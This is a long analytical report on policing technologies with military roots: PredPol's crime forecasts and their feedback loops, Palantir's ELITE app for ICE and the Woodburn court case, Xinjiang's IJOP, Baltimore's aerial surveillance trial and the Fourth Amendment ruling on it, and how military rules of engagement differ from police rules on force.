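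The group's scientific papers suggest a more mixed origin. Mohler and colleagues published the underlying method in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011) and fitted it to burglaries recorded by the Los Angeles police. They built on a criminological finding called near-repeat victimisation, which is that after a burglary, the same house and its neighbours are at higher risk for some weeks. The mathematics came from the study of earthquakes. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, also paid for the group's crime research. The group's paper applying this kind of model to deaths in Iraq appeared in 2012, a year after the burglary paper.

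Truthout quotes a 2009 report in which the researchers told the military that their work with the Los Angeles police "will provide the Army with a plethora of new data-intensive predictive algorithms". That sentence describes a benefit to the Army from work in Los Angeles, although Truthout reads the report as a plan to bring military algorithms to the city. PredPol can fairly be called a product of partly Army-funded research. But there is little sign that anyone proved it against insurgents before police used it, so police buyers can't judge it by its performance in war.

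### A model borrowed from earthquakes

PredPol divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and estimates the rate of crime in each. In the version that its developers tested with police, the expected rate in a square at time *t* is:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θ* × *ω* × e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the square's background rate, and the sum covers every past crime in the square, where *tᵢ* is the time of each crime. *θ* is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and *ω* is how fast the effect fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of one burglary per hundred days, and both *θ* and *ω* are 0.1, with time in days. A burglary immediately doubles the expected rate from 0.01 to 0.02 per day, and after a week the rate has fallen about halfway back. The 2011 version also let a crime raise the rate in places nearby, just as an earthquake makes others nearby more likely.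 The software ranks the squares, and officers get a map of the top ones for their shift.

The formula counts only crimes that police recorded. This may be tolerable for burglary, since victims usually report break-ins wherever the patrols are, but drug possession mostly enters the records when an officer finds it. Suppose two districts have equal drug use, but police made 60 arrests in one last year and 40 in the other. A forecast based on those arrests sends patrols to the first district. If they make 30 more arrests there and none in the second, the totals become 90 and 40. The forecast then looks better supported, and nothing in the data would show that drug use is the same in both districts.

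In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records clustered in a few largely Black and Latino areas, and the algorithm would have sent patrols to those areas. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra records back into it. The forecasts for those places kept rising relative to the rest of the city.

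The study was a simulation and used none of PredPol's actual forecasts, as The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, points out. The Los Angeles police used the product on property crime, where the feedback loop should be weaker. A reviewer can deal with much of the problem by removing from the list any offences that police mostly discover for themselves.

### What the tests of PredPol found

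The first trial in Los Angeles covered the Foothill area of the San Fernando Valley, where by 2012 officers got daily maps showing 20 squares to patrol. A captain told Truthout that Foothill had led the city's other patrol areas in crime reduction in every week of 2012. This is weak evidence that the maps worked, because crime might have fallen in Foothill anyway.

The developers then ran a much better test. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the algorithm with crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two of the Kent police in England. In Los Angeles, the researchers chose at random each day whether officers got the algorithm's squares or the analyst's. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Patrols that followed the algorithm were associated with an average fall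 in crime of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts had no statistically significant effect.

This is the best evidence in PredPol's favour, and it compares the product with what it would replace, which few evaluations of police technology do. But several of the researchers had a financial interest in the result. The 7.4% also comes from relating crime to the time officers spent in the squares, which was not assigned at random as the maps were. Officers may have stayed longer on quiet days.

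The trial didn't settle who would be subject to the extra patrols. The Markup describes two later studies by PredPol's founders. One used the Los Angeles data and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the algorithm or an analyst had chosen the squares. The other estimated that in Indianapolis, Latino residents would have had two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to shrink the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol didn't adopt it, and its chief executive told The Markup that the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates".

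The Markup's own analysis, published in 2021, was the first independent one to use real forecasts, which the company had left unprotected on the internet. Reporters matched 5.9 million forecasts for 38 US cities and counties with census data on neighbourhoods of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in neighbourhoods with fewer forecasts than the median, or none. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 places, low-income households were over-represented in the most targeted neighbourhoods.

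These numbers show where the forecasts fell but not whether they were wrong, since poorer areas often do have more burglaries and their residents may want the patrols. The Markup couldn't find out what officers did with the forecasts because nearly every department refused to provide the data. In the 11 places that released arrest records, the arrest rate in a forecast area was the same on days with a forecast as on days without one. Patrols can deter crime without leading to arrests, so this doesn't prove the software failed, but it gives a police chief no reason to renew the contract.

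In 2023 the same newsroom checked how often the forecasts came true in Plainfield, New Jersey. It examined 23,631 forecasts from 2018 for places that police had not patrolled, so that patrols would not have deterred the predicted crimes. Fewer than 100 forecasts matched a later reported crime of the predicted type, a hit rate below 0.5%. The hit rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. A Plainfield captain said that the department had hardly used the product before dropping it.

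The Los Angeles and Plainfield results can both be right. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or nearly 670 of PredPol's squares, so a square picked at random would almost never be right for a given shift. An algorithm could therefore beat both chance and an analyst while still being wrong more than 99 times in 100. That may be good enough for choosing which streets to drive down on a quiet night, but it gives no reason to suspect anybody in the square. US courts let officers count a "high-crime area" as one factor towards reasonable suspicion, so a department that buys such forecasts should forbid officers to cite them as grounds for a stop.

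Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing its budget. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. By then SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, had hired Geolitica's engineers and arranged to take over its patents and customers. Buyers may therefore be offered the same method under another product's name.

### Palantir's path to city police and immigration officers

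Palantir's software mainly joins records that others collected. In the Iraq and Afghanistan pilots, an analyst could link a bomb's location to earlier attacks and to people seen nearby. Detectives link arrests, licence plates and addresses in much the same way, which is probably why the software moved so easily to police work.

Police in Los Angeles used a points system to rank people. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who observed the department for long periods, describes it in *Big Data Surveillance* (2017). A person got five points each for a violent criminal history, a gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every recorded contact with police added one more. Analysts used Palantir to compile bulletins on the people with the most points, and patrol officers went looking for them. Since each stop added a point, frequent stops moved a person up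 the list, which gave officers a reason to stop them again. This is the same feedback loop as in the Oakland example, but applied to people instead of neighbourhoods. The department ended the programme in 2019.

Palantir initially worked for ICE's criminal investigators. By 2017 its case management system could give them access to data from intelligence agencies, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Enables Immigration Agents to Access Information From the CIA* (2017). Deportation officers, whose work is mostly civil, also gained access to these systems. Biometric Update's *Palantir, ICE and the quiet expansion of a biometric dragnet* cites an admission in a 2020 email that one of the systems, FALCON, had no automatic way to close the accounts of people who should no longer have access.

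Deportation became Palantir's main task at ICE in 2025. Its staff took part in a three-week sprint to build prototypes, and ICE then expanded its contract. On an internal page quoted in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*, Palantir described the purpose as giving customers tools for "fair treatment and legal protections for individuals across the spectrum of immigration status". ICE awarded the main contract without competition on the grounds that the work was urgent and only Palantir could deliver in time. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) object that an agency can't keep using its dependence on a supplier to justify becoming more dependent.

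This last move, from criminal investigation to deportation, matters more to a reviewer than the one from Iraq to Los Angeles. A criminal investigator usually starts with a crime and looks for the person who did it, while a deportation officer who has to meet an arrest target starts with a very long list and looks for whoever is easiest to find.

### ELITE and its address scores

This work led to an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described its user guide in January 2026. An officer opens a map of potential deportation targets and selects people one at a time, or draws a shape to see everyone inside it. Each person has a dossier with a photo, date of birth, immigration file number and address. The dossier also gives the address's source and a confidence score out of 100, based on the source and the age of the data. An officer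 can look up 50 people at once.

The sources named in the guide include CLEAR, apparently a commercial database from Thomson Reuters, as well as the Department of Health and Human Services and the agency that handles immigration applications. At a trade fair in May 2026, an ICE official said that Palantir had opened up 30 to 40 datasets to the agency, and that investigative work which used to take hours now took 10 to 15 minutes (Harici, *Palantir systems give ICE agents access to 20 million person target list*). In October, *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) reported that ICE had also passed voter records to the company.

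Suppose the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that 60% of the addresses with a score of 60 are correct. Officers who visit 50 such addresses should then expect about 20 to be wrong. The table repeats this calculation for the two example scores in the guide and for one very low score.

| Address score | Right doors out of 50 | Wrong doors out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 98.95 | 49 or 50 | 0 or 1 |
| 77.25 | about 39 | about 11 |
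| 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 45 |

Nobody outside the agency knows whether the scores are calibrated. A number based on the type and age of a record looks like a probability but may not be one. ICE could check with little effort by recording what officers found at each address and comparing the results with the scores. A reviewer should ask for that comparison first.

Even a perfect address score covers only whether the person lives there, not whether ICE may deport them. If one record in ten is out of date on that point, for example because the person has since become a citizen, only 27 of the 50 visits at a score of 60 would reach someone ICE may arrest. The guide warns officers to "do your due diligence on each target to confirm removability prior to action".

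### What officers did with it in Woodburn

On 30 October 2025, immigration officers waited in unmarked cars outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon. They stopped a van, broke its window and pulled out a 45-year-old woman, known in court records as M-J-M-A-. Her lawyers say officers arrested more than 30 other people in the same operation.

That December, one of the officers, identified as JB, gave testimony, and 404 Media bought the transcript. JB described ELITE as "kind of like Google Maps" and said it showed how many people were living in an area and how likely they were to be there. Officers would head for the denser areas and skip a house with a single pin and a 10% likelihood. Another officer testified that there were verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

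Under an order like that, the map can make weak scores attractive. A house with one 90% pin gives 0.9 expected arrests. An apartment complex with 30 pins at 10% each gives three, although 27 of the 30 addresses would be wrong. An officer who chooses by expected arrests goes to the complex. The score was made to rank addresses for particular people, but adding it up over an area turns it into a reason for a sweep.

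The judge in the case, Mustafa Kasubhai, wrote in February 2026 that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they expected to find farm workers. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* summarises his opinion. ELITE's map plotted people with an "immigration nexus". That could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and could include people who had since become citizens. The opinion also cites testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

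That morning, officers ran the van's number plate and found that its registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. After the stop, an officer photographed the woman with Mobile Fortify, which returned only a "similar person", and a second search returned somebody else.

Kasubhai barred ICE from making warrantless arrests in Oregon unless the officer first has probable cause to believe that the particular person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. ICE must also report on such arrests every 30 days, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government pointed to a January memo that already told officers to make and record this judgement, and appealed in April. In June the judge certified the case as a class action, and Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* shows it still active in November.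 The order regulates the arrest, the one step that a court could easily examine, and leaves ELITE in use.

### The replies, and the missing privacy assessment

Palantir told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that ICE uses ELITE for "prioritized enforcement", to find likely addresses for specific people such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. Palantir described its own role as integrating data that ICE can already access, under data-sharing agreements and privacy law, and pointed to audit logs that nobody can erase. EFF replied that the testimony in Oregon contradicts this account. It also cited the user guide's passage on "Special Operations", which covers groups of people chosen by ICE's leadership. The passage shows officers how to switch off filters to display every target in the group. The audit logs would be the best evidence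 in the dispute, but they help only if someone independent can read them.

The Department of Homeland Security describes something much smaller in its public inventory of AI systems. The AI in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE) consists of commercial language models that extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants. The department first presumed that ELITE was "high-impact", a label that brings extra testing and oversight, then decided it wasn't, because its outputs are only tidied-up addresses and officers check them before acting.

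The entry may describe the language models accurately and still mislead readers about the app. The confidence score could be an ordinary formula, and the map needs no AI, so an AI inventory may not cover the parts that direct officers to an apartment complex. A reviewer should classify the decision that the whole product supports, regardless of how much of the product counts as AI. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that the label matters because without it the department probably doesn't have to follow federal risk-management rules for AI.

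The E-Government Act of 2002 requires the department to publish a privacy impact assessment for systems that handle personal data, whether or not they carry that label. The department's own inventory confirms that ELITE handles such data. In September, Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the department had never published an assessment for the app. Five ICE officials told Loftus that ELITE comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. The agency had just hired more than 12,000 people, and thousands of them started work before their background checks had cleared. One new officer said that they could use ELITE without full clearance. Neither the department nor Palantir responded to Loftus.

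The department has almost stopped producing these assessments. Mary Ellen Callahan, its former chief privacy officer, said her office published 228 in three and a half years, or about 65 a year. In the past year it published one, according to Direct Message News' *ICE gave 12,000 new hires access to a surveillance tool* (2026). The department assessed one of the databases behind ELITE in 2019, six years before the app existed.

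An assessment would have had to set out where the data come from, who can see them and how someone can correct a wrong record. ICE's handling of Medicaid data shows why this matters. In December 2025 a federal judge ruled that health officials could give ICE certain details about immigrants without lawful status. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in January the officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, many of them in the country legally, and that ICE passed it to Palantir. The judge paused the sharing in May. In July ICE found that half a dozen users still had copies, and an official conceded that the agency couldn't be sure it had located every version. Palantir said it had purged the file on the government's instruction.

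A second law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, may apply. When federal agencies match their records by computer, the Act can require them to have a written agreement, and to notify the person and allow them to correct the data before taking any adverse action. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public sign of an agreement or notice for ELITE, though they note that it may not count as a matching programme under the Act. Germany's constitutional court, by contrast, has ruled directly on this kind of police data analysis and set limits on it.

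### IJOP in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, use a comparable system that no independent court reviews. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, built it. This is the platform's strongest link to the military, since the police appear to have been its customers from the start.

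For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's police app and reverse-engineered it with help from a German security company. The code lists 36 types of people for police attention, including those who rarely talk to their neighbours or often avoid using the front door. It also flags 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. If a household uses an unusually large amount of electricity, the app can send an officer to ask why and record the answer.

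Few of these signs are plausibly linked to violence, and each is common among people who have done nothing wrong. Violence is so rare in a whole population that nearly everyone flagged would be harmless even if the signs predicted it much better. An error rate is also hard to define here, because the authorities treat the behaviour itself as the offence.

According to the *China Cables* (2019), leaked documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training", their term for detention in a camp without charge or trial. While the officers in Woodburn had to explain their map to a judge within five weeks, people flagged by IJOP had no lawyer to ask for the score and no court in which to contest it.

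## Deciding whether police may record a whole city from the air

Face scanners and crime forecasts often do worse when they move from military to police use, because the new setting is harder. But wide-area aerial cameras became more powerful when they moved from Iraq to Baltimore, because the city's street cameras and licence plate readers could help police identify a person who appeared from the air only as a moving dot.

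A wide-area camera on a circling aircraft photographs many square miles about once a second and stores every image. US forces used such cameras in Iraq to find the people who planted roadside bombs. After an explosion, analysts ran the images of the spot backwards until they saw somebody stop there. They followed that person's car back to the house it had come from and forward to wherever it went next. Nobody had to suspect the car beforehand, because the camera had recorded every car. Ross McNutt, who had developed cameras of this kind for the Air Force, founded Persistent Surveillance Systems in Ohio and offered the method to police.

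### From a dot to a name

The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University School of Law, audited the company's work in Baltimore. It reports that each image covered roughly 32 square miles, and later up to 45. A person appeared as one to a few pixels and a car as 15 to 20. Analysts could sometimes make out a car's colour or a sunroof, but never a number plate or a face. They could hardly tell a person from a bush until the person moved.

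The more ground a camera covers, the less detail it records. If each pixel covers a patch of ground half as wide, the same camera can film only a quarter of the area, or 8 square miles instead of 32. The company chose wider coverage, and also capped the resolution in its software to protect privacy. Judges noted in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) that the cap was a setting that a later contract could change.

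Software stitched the images into one map of the city per second. An analyst made a *track* by marking the dot that represented a person or car in one image, then finding it again in each later image. A person on foot moves only four or five feet between images, but a car at 30 miles an hour moves 44 feet, which in traffic is enough for an analyst to confuse it with a neighbouring car. A buyer should ask how often finished tracks switch from one car to another. Clouds also interrupted tracks. An analyst needed at least two hours to follow someone through one hour of images.

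The track showed the second at which the dot passed each street camera or plate reader, so a detective knew which footage to pull. Analysts tracked one person past more than 70 of the city's cameras. In another case, the resolution of the aerial images was too low to identify a man, but the track led past a shop's camera, and detectives ran his face from its footage through face recognition and arrested him.

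### The flights of 2016

Baltimore police first tried the system in January 2016 without telling the mayor, the city council or other elected officials, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the flights that August, after the plane had filmed for about 300 hours. The mayor said she had only recently learned of the programme but supported it. Police ended the programme anyway because the public reacted so badly.

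The Police Foundation, a research group in Washington, later reviewed the flights. According to Baltimore Fishbowl, it concluded that the programme hadn't been secret and only extended technology that police already used. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the mayor's statement. The foundation also credited the footage with advancing the investigations of seven shootings, but police had kept such poor records that nobody could study the results properly. The Baltimore Sun later found, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that the footage may or may not have helped to close one of about 100 murder cases.

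### The terms of the 2020 trial

The second attempt was public. The police commissioner, Michael Harrison, announced it in December 2019, two months after calling himself sceptical of the idea. Police held one public meeting in person and streamed two presentations on Facebook after the pandemic stopped the others. On 1 April 2020 the Board of Estimates, which approves the city's contracts, accepted the terms in a single vote. The trial had a budget of about $3.7 million. Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropy, paid for it and for most of the outside evaluations. The planes flew from 1 May to 31 October.

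The contract allowed detectives to ask for help with four types of crime: murders and attempted murders, shootings with injuries, armed robberies and carjackings. The company had 18 hours to send a first briefing and 72 hours for a full report, with tracks from before and after the crime. Between 15 and 25 analysts worked in two shifts, seven days a week.

The table sets the main promises against what the Policing Project and the evaluators at RAND, a research organisation, found.

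| What police or the contract promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| Three planes would film about 90% of the city each day | One plane flew at first and a second joined after nearly two months; the third never filmed |
| Flights only in daylight | Kept |
| Only the four types of crime | Kept, although analysts also tracked witnesses and suspects' contacts |
| No live tracking except in an emergency | Kept; the nearest case ran a few hours behind |
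| Tracks of people to and from crime scenes | Police also had analysts watch homes and follow cars with no crime scene in the images |
| Deletion after 45 days unless an investigation needed the images | The company kept most of the images |
| An independent auditor | The auditor began work in July, after two months of flights |

Police had fewer planes than intended, so they had to choose where to fly. In the first five months, 99% of flights covered the mainly Black neighbourhoods of East and West Baltimore. The Pulitzer Center reports that the cameras also recorded large Black Lives Matter protests.

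Supporters could point to a survey of 844 residents. The University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation* reports that researchers deliberately included more people from poor and high-crime areas. But the response rate was 5.2%, so the survey provides little evidence about the residents who didn't answer. The city council could not set detailed rules for the programme, because Maryland law left control of the city's police to the state legislature. The Policing Project considered this lack of democratic control the trial's greatest weakness.

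### How many crimes it helped to solve

RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021) reports that the planes provided evidence in 10% of the crimes they were meant to help with. Many crimes happened at night or outside the area a plane was filming. Police also solve many cases by arresting someone at the scene, so the researchers looked separately at crimes still unsolved after a day. Among these, police cleared cases with aerial evidence at a rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it. The difference was statistically significant, and RAND estimated that the programme may have helped solve 11 additional serious crimes in six months.

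Dividing the budget by the estimated 11 additional crimes solved gives about $335,000 per crime. That figure is rough, because the trial flew fewer planes than the budget assumed and investigations were still open. A city with 335 murders in 2020 might reasonably consider that a fair price. But the estimate of 11 is even less certain. Nobody assigned aerial evidence at random, and the shootings a plane can film happen outdoors in daylight, when there may also be more witnesses. RAND compared similar cases to reduce this problem but couldn't remove it.

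Police reported similar figures. According to CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program*, police had aerial evidence in 107 of 874 cases and closed 24% of those, compared with 18% of the cases without it.

A comparison of cases also cannot detect citywide effects. Robbers might wait until dark, or detectives might spend so much time on cases with aerial evidence that other cases suffer. RAND planned a citywide assessment of such effects for April 2022, and warned that its first report drew no conclusion about the programme's overall effectiveness.

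### What police did beyond crime scenes

During the trial, police and the company began using what they called Supplemental Requests, a term that is not in the contract. These let detectives ask for tracks even when the plane hadn't filmed the crime. In one case, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and followed the people who came and went. In another, they used plate readers to find the same car on different days and listed 11 stops it made on three days in July. For one of those days, they noted that a woman was driving.

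The department's lawyers had approved these requests, and each still concerned one of the four types of crime. But when every track must start at a crime scene, an auditor can check afterwards that the crime happened at that place and time. If a detective can pick any house, the auditor must rely on the detective's word that the house mattered. Police did refuse one further use, searching for people with outstanding warrants, because they decided the contract didn't allow it.

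The company tried to limit the legal risk by capping each multi-day investigation at four days, with a Supreme Court case about a week of phone location data in mind. However, a detective could exceed the cap by making several requests in the same investigation, although the Policing Project found no case of this.

Deletion failed for a less deliberate reason. The software couldn't reliably save part of an image, and the company thought prosecutors or defence lawyers might later want the rest. So whenever a request produced relevant footage, the company kept that entire day's images of every neighbourhood the planes had filmed. Baltimore has enough shootings and robberies that the company kept the images from most days. Police could then use them in other investigations. A reviewer who sees a 45-day deletion deadline in a contract should ask what suspends it and how often that will happen.

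### Why the court called it a search

Community activists sued in April 2020. They included Erricka Bridgeford, whose anti-violence work takes her to the scenes of shootings, which made her more likely than most people to appear in the images. A district judge refused to stop the flights. On 5 November, after the planes had stopped flying, an appeals panel upheld that decision two to one. The majority thought the system could follow a person for at most twelve hours.

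The Policing Project knew this was wrong. It had warned the city's lawyers by phone and in writing before the hearing, and they had filed a correction that still left out much of what police were doing. The group then sent its audit to the court and asked for a rehearing. Police lawyers replied that by "tracking over the course of several days" they had meant one uninterrupted track. All 15 judges reheard the case, and in June 2021 they ruled against the police, eight to seven.

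Watching someone on a public street usually isn't a search under the Fourth Amendment. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a car on a single journey using a radio beeper. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices agreed that tracking a car by GPS for 28 days was different. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements, so police generally need a warrant for detailed records of where someone's phone has been.

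Chief Judge Roger Gregory, writing for the majority, grouped Baltimore's programme with the tracking in *Jones* and *Carpenter*. With at least 45 days of images, police could pick anyone and trace their recent movements. Gregory compared this to putting an ankle monitor on every person in the city. An observer can learn about someone's religion, illness or love affair from a month of trips, but little from a single trip to a clinic. The majority concluded that police carry out a search when they access the images and need a warrant to do so.

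The city mainly argued that the planes recorded people only as anonymous dots, lost track of them indoors and didn't fly at night. Gregory replied that the records in the earlier cases had gaps too. The GPS device in *Jones* was accurate to within 50 to 100 feet, and the phone data in *Carpenter* placed the suspect within an area of up to four square miles. Most people sleep at home, so a dot that enters a house at dusk and one that leaves it in the morning are probably the same person. Police could also use plate readers and street cameras to find that person again.

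Gregory cited research on 1.5 million phone users, which found that four random location points were enough to single out 95% of them. This is weaker support than it looks, because phone records keep all of a person's points together under one number, while an analyst using aerial footage has to rebuild that link each time the dot representing a person goes indoors. The car with 11 stops is better evidence because analysts did rebuild the link in that case. The majority mentioned this example but said it wasn't relying on the audit, which was not part of the trial record.

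### What the dissent answered

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who wrote the main dissent, thought the court should have dismissed the appeal in one paragraph because the flights had ended. He also objected that the majority had replaced the district judge's findings with its own, based on a record of under 100 pages that the parties had put together in a few weeks. That objection is fair, but a fuller record would probably have hurt the police's case, given what the auditors had found.

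Wilkinson relied on older cases in which the Supreme Court let police photograph a back garden from a plane at 1,000 feet. If that was legal, he couldn't see how recording people as featureless dots on a public street could be worse. The majority replied that police on those flights watched one place for a short time and didn't build a record of everyone's movements.

Wilkinson also compared the planes to drunk-driving checkpoints, where police may stop every driver without suspecting any of them. The earlier panel had reasoned similarly. Brennan Center's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, et al. v. Baltimore Police Department* (2020) summarises a brief in which civil liberties groups objected that such exceptions don't cover ordinary criminal investigation. The checkpoint comparison looks weak, because finding out who shot somebody is ordinary criminal investigation.

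Judge Wilkinson's practical warning that cities may turn to something more intrusive if courts rule out the planes deserves more attention. He pointed to Chicago's 35,000 street cameras, which can zoom in on small objects. He also thought Baltimore's voters should decide how to weigh privacy against preventing murders. Only five of the seven dissenters, including Wilkinson, signed the part of his opinion that defended the programme under the Fourth Amendment. One of the other two agreed with him only that the appeal was moot.

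### What the ruling changed

Local politics had already stopped the planes by the time the activists won in court. Baltimore elected a mayor who opposed the programme, and the Board of Estimates ended the contract in February 2021, four months before the ruling. The company had also deleted most of the 6.7 million images. The lawsuit could continue because the company kept about 14% of them, cropped to the surroundings of the tracks in some 200 cases, roughly 150 of which were still open investigations.

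The activists had asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. The ACLU of Maryland, whose lawyers helped bring the case, said the ruling would stop police from accessing the data. The ruling didn't require police to destroy the data, and the majority thought they could still give files to prosecutors, defence lawyers and courts in individual cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* lists the lawsuit as ongoing.

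Still, the ruling made the flights harder to resume than the vote alone had. When a judge asked whether they might resume, the city's lawyer answered, "Not under this Mayor." A new mayor could reverse a political decision, but would now also have to show that the flights comply with the Fourth Amendment. The precedent binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia, North Carolina and South Carolina. Courts elsewhere may or may not agree with the eight of 15 judges behind the ruling, so police lawyers there have to start from *Carpenter*.

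A city might try to comply by filming everyone and requiring a judge's warrant before anyone looks at the images. The court didn't rule on this. It treated accessing the images as the search, which seems to allow for such an arrangement, but it also likened the programme to a "21st century general search" because the programme collected the movements of innocent people. A warrant for the hour around a shooting would be much easier to justify than one for everybody who visits a suspect's mother.

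The decision doesn't apply to most other cameras. A drone that follows one suspect for an afternoon is closer to the short operations that courts have allowed, whether local police or a border agency flies it. Baltimore also kept its street cameras and plate readers. During the trial flights, the city's policy let police keep plate-reader records for 18 months, about 12 times as long as the limit promised for the planes' recordings.

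## Replacing rules of engagement with police rules on force

If an analyst follows the wrong car in aerial footage, detectives lose a few hours or question the wrong driver. Mistakes are far more serious when a system carries a weapon or locates threats for an armed officer. Military developers design such systems around rules of engagement, and a police department that buys one has to find those rules in the product and replace them with police rules on force.

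### When soldiers may fire, and when police may

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues standing rules of engagement for US forces, and commanders add to them for each operation. Once a competent authority has declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack its members on sight. They may use force against anyone else only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against US forces or the people they protect. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force, but in the 2005 edition of the rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". A man burying a shell beside a road may show hostile intent even if the next convoy is an hour away.

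Soldiers must also have *positive identification*, which the cards that US troops carried in Iraq defined as reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military one. They don't need to know the person's name. Finally, commanders weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage, sometimes using a threshold for expected civilian deaths. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Secretary had to approve any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The threshold only determines who must approve a strike, and every strike must be proportionate whether or not it exceeds the threshold.

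In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police officers may shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), it held that courts should generally judge police force by whether it was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene.

| | Soldiers in combat | Police |
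|---|---|---|
| Why this person? | Membership of a hostile force, a hostile act or hostile intent | Something this person is doing or has done |
| How close is the danger? | Imminent, which can mean an hour away | Imminent, usually in the sense that waiting would risk a life |
| How sure must they be? | Reasonably certain that the target is a military one | Specific facts showing that this person is dangerous |
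| Must they try something milder first? | Generally not, against a lawful target | Depends on the jurisdiction |
| How much harm to bystanders is acceptable? | Not excessive compared with the military advantage | No accepted number |

Jurisdictions differ on how far police must prefer milder alternatives to force. The US Constitution requires force to be reasonable, which is a looser test than necessity. California has required deadly force to be necessary since 2020, and the European Convention on Human Rights permits it only when "absolutely necessary".

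No American police chief could approve a shooting on the grounds that it would probably kill only two bystanders. But many federal courts have held that police have not "seized" a bystander they hit by accident, so the victim often can't sue under the Fourth Amendment. Departments shouldn't treat the low risk of losing a lawsuit as permission to endanger bystanders.

### The military's separate rules for use at home

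Inside the United States, the US military uses *standing rules for the use of force* instead of its combat rules, the standing rules of engagement. Both sets are in the same document, and the rules on force cover troops who help civil authorities or guard bases. Under them, force is normally a last resort, and troops must use the minimum necessary. They may use deadly force only for listed purposes, such as stopping an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when lesser means have failed or wouldn't reasonably work. A commander who wants broader rules for a mission has to ask the Secretary of Defense.

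A police department that leaves a system on its combat settings may be using rules that the Army doesn't allow its own soldiers to use on the same street. The Army's domestic rules wouldn't work unchanged as police policy either. For example, they let troops use deadly force to protect property vital to national security, such as nuclear weapons.

The Pentagon applies similar caution before it sends troops. Mark Nevitt, a law professor whose essay appears alongside Voss's *Tracking Domestic Deployments of the U.S. Military*, lists six criteria for judging a civil agency's request for help. One is lethality, the chance that troops will use lethal force or face it. During the 1992 Los Angeles riots, the general in charge of the federal forces approved only 20% of requests for law enforcement support, whereas the state-led National Guard had been approving virtually all such requests. Voss also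 found that the limits on what troops may do in a given deployment are often not public, so police can't count on having a current military policy to copy.

Marines who went out with the police in 1992 showed how much a trained response matters. James Delk, a National Guard general who served in the riots, later described a call to a house in Compton. Someone fired a shotgun through the door, and a police officer shouted "cover me". Police use the phrase to mean aim and be ready, but Marines use it to mean open fire. The Marines put more than 200 rounds into the house and, by luck, hit nobody.

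### Where combat rules sit in a machine

In a machine, the equivalent of that misunderstanding could be a setting that nobody at the police department has checked. A reviewer should check the alert threshold, the list of target classes, the default response, and the time allowed for human review.

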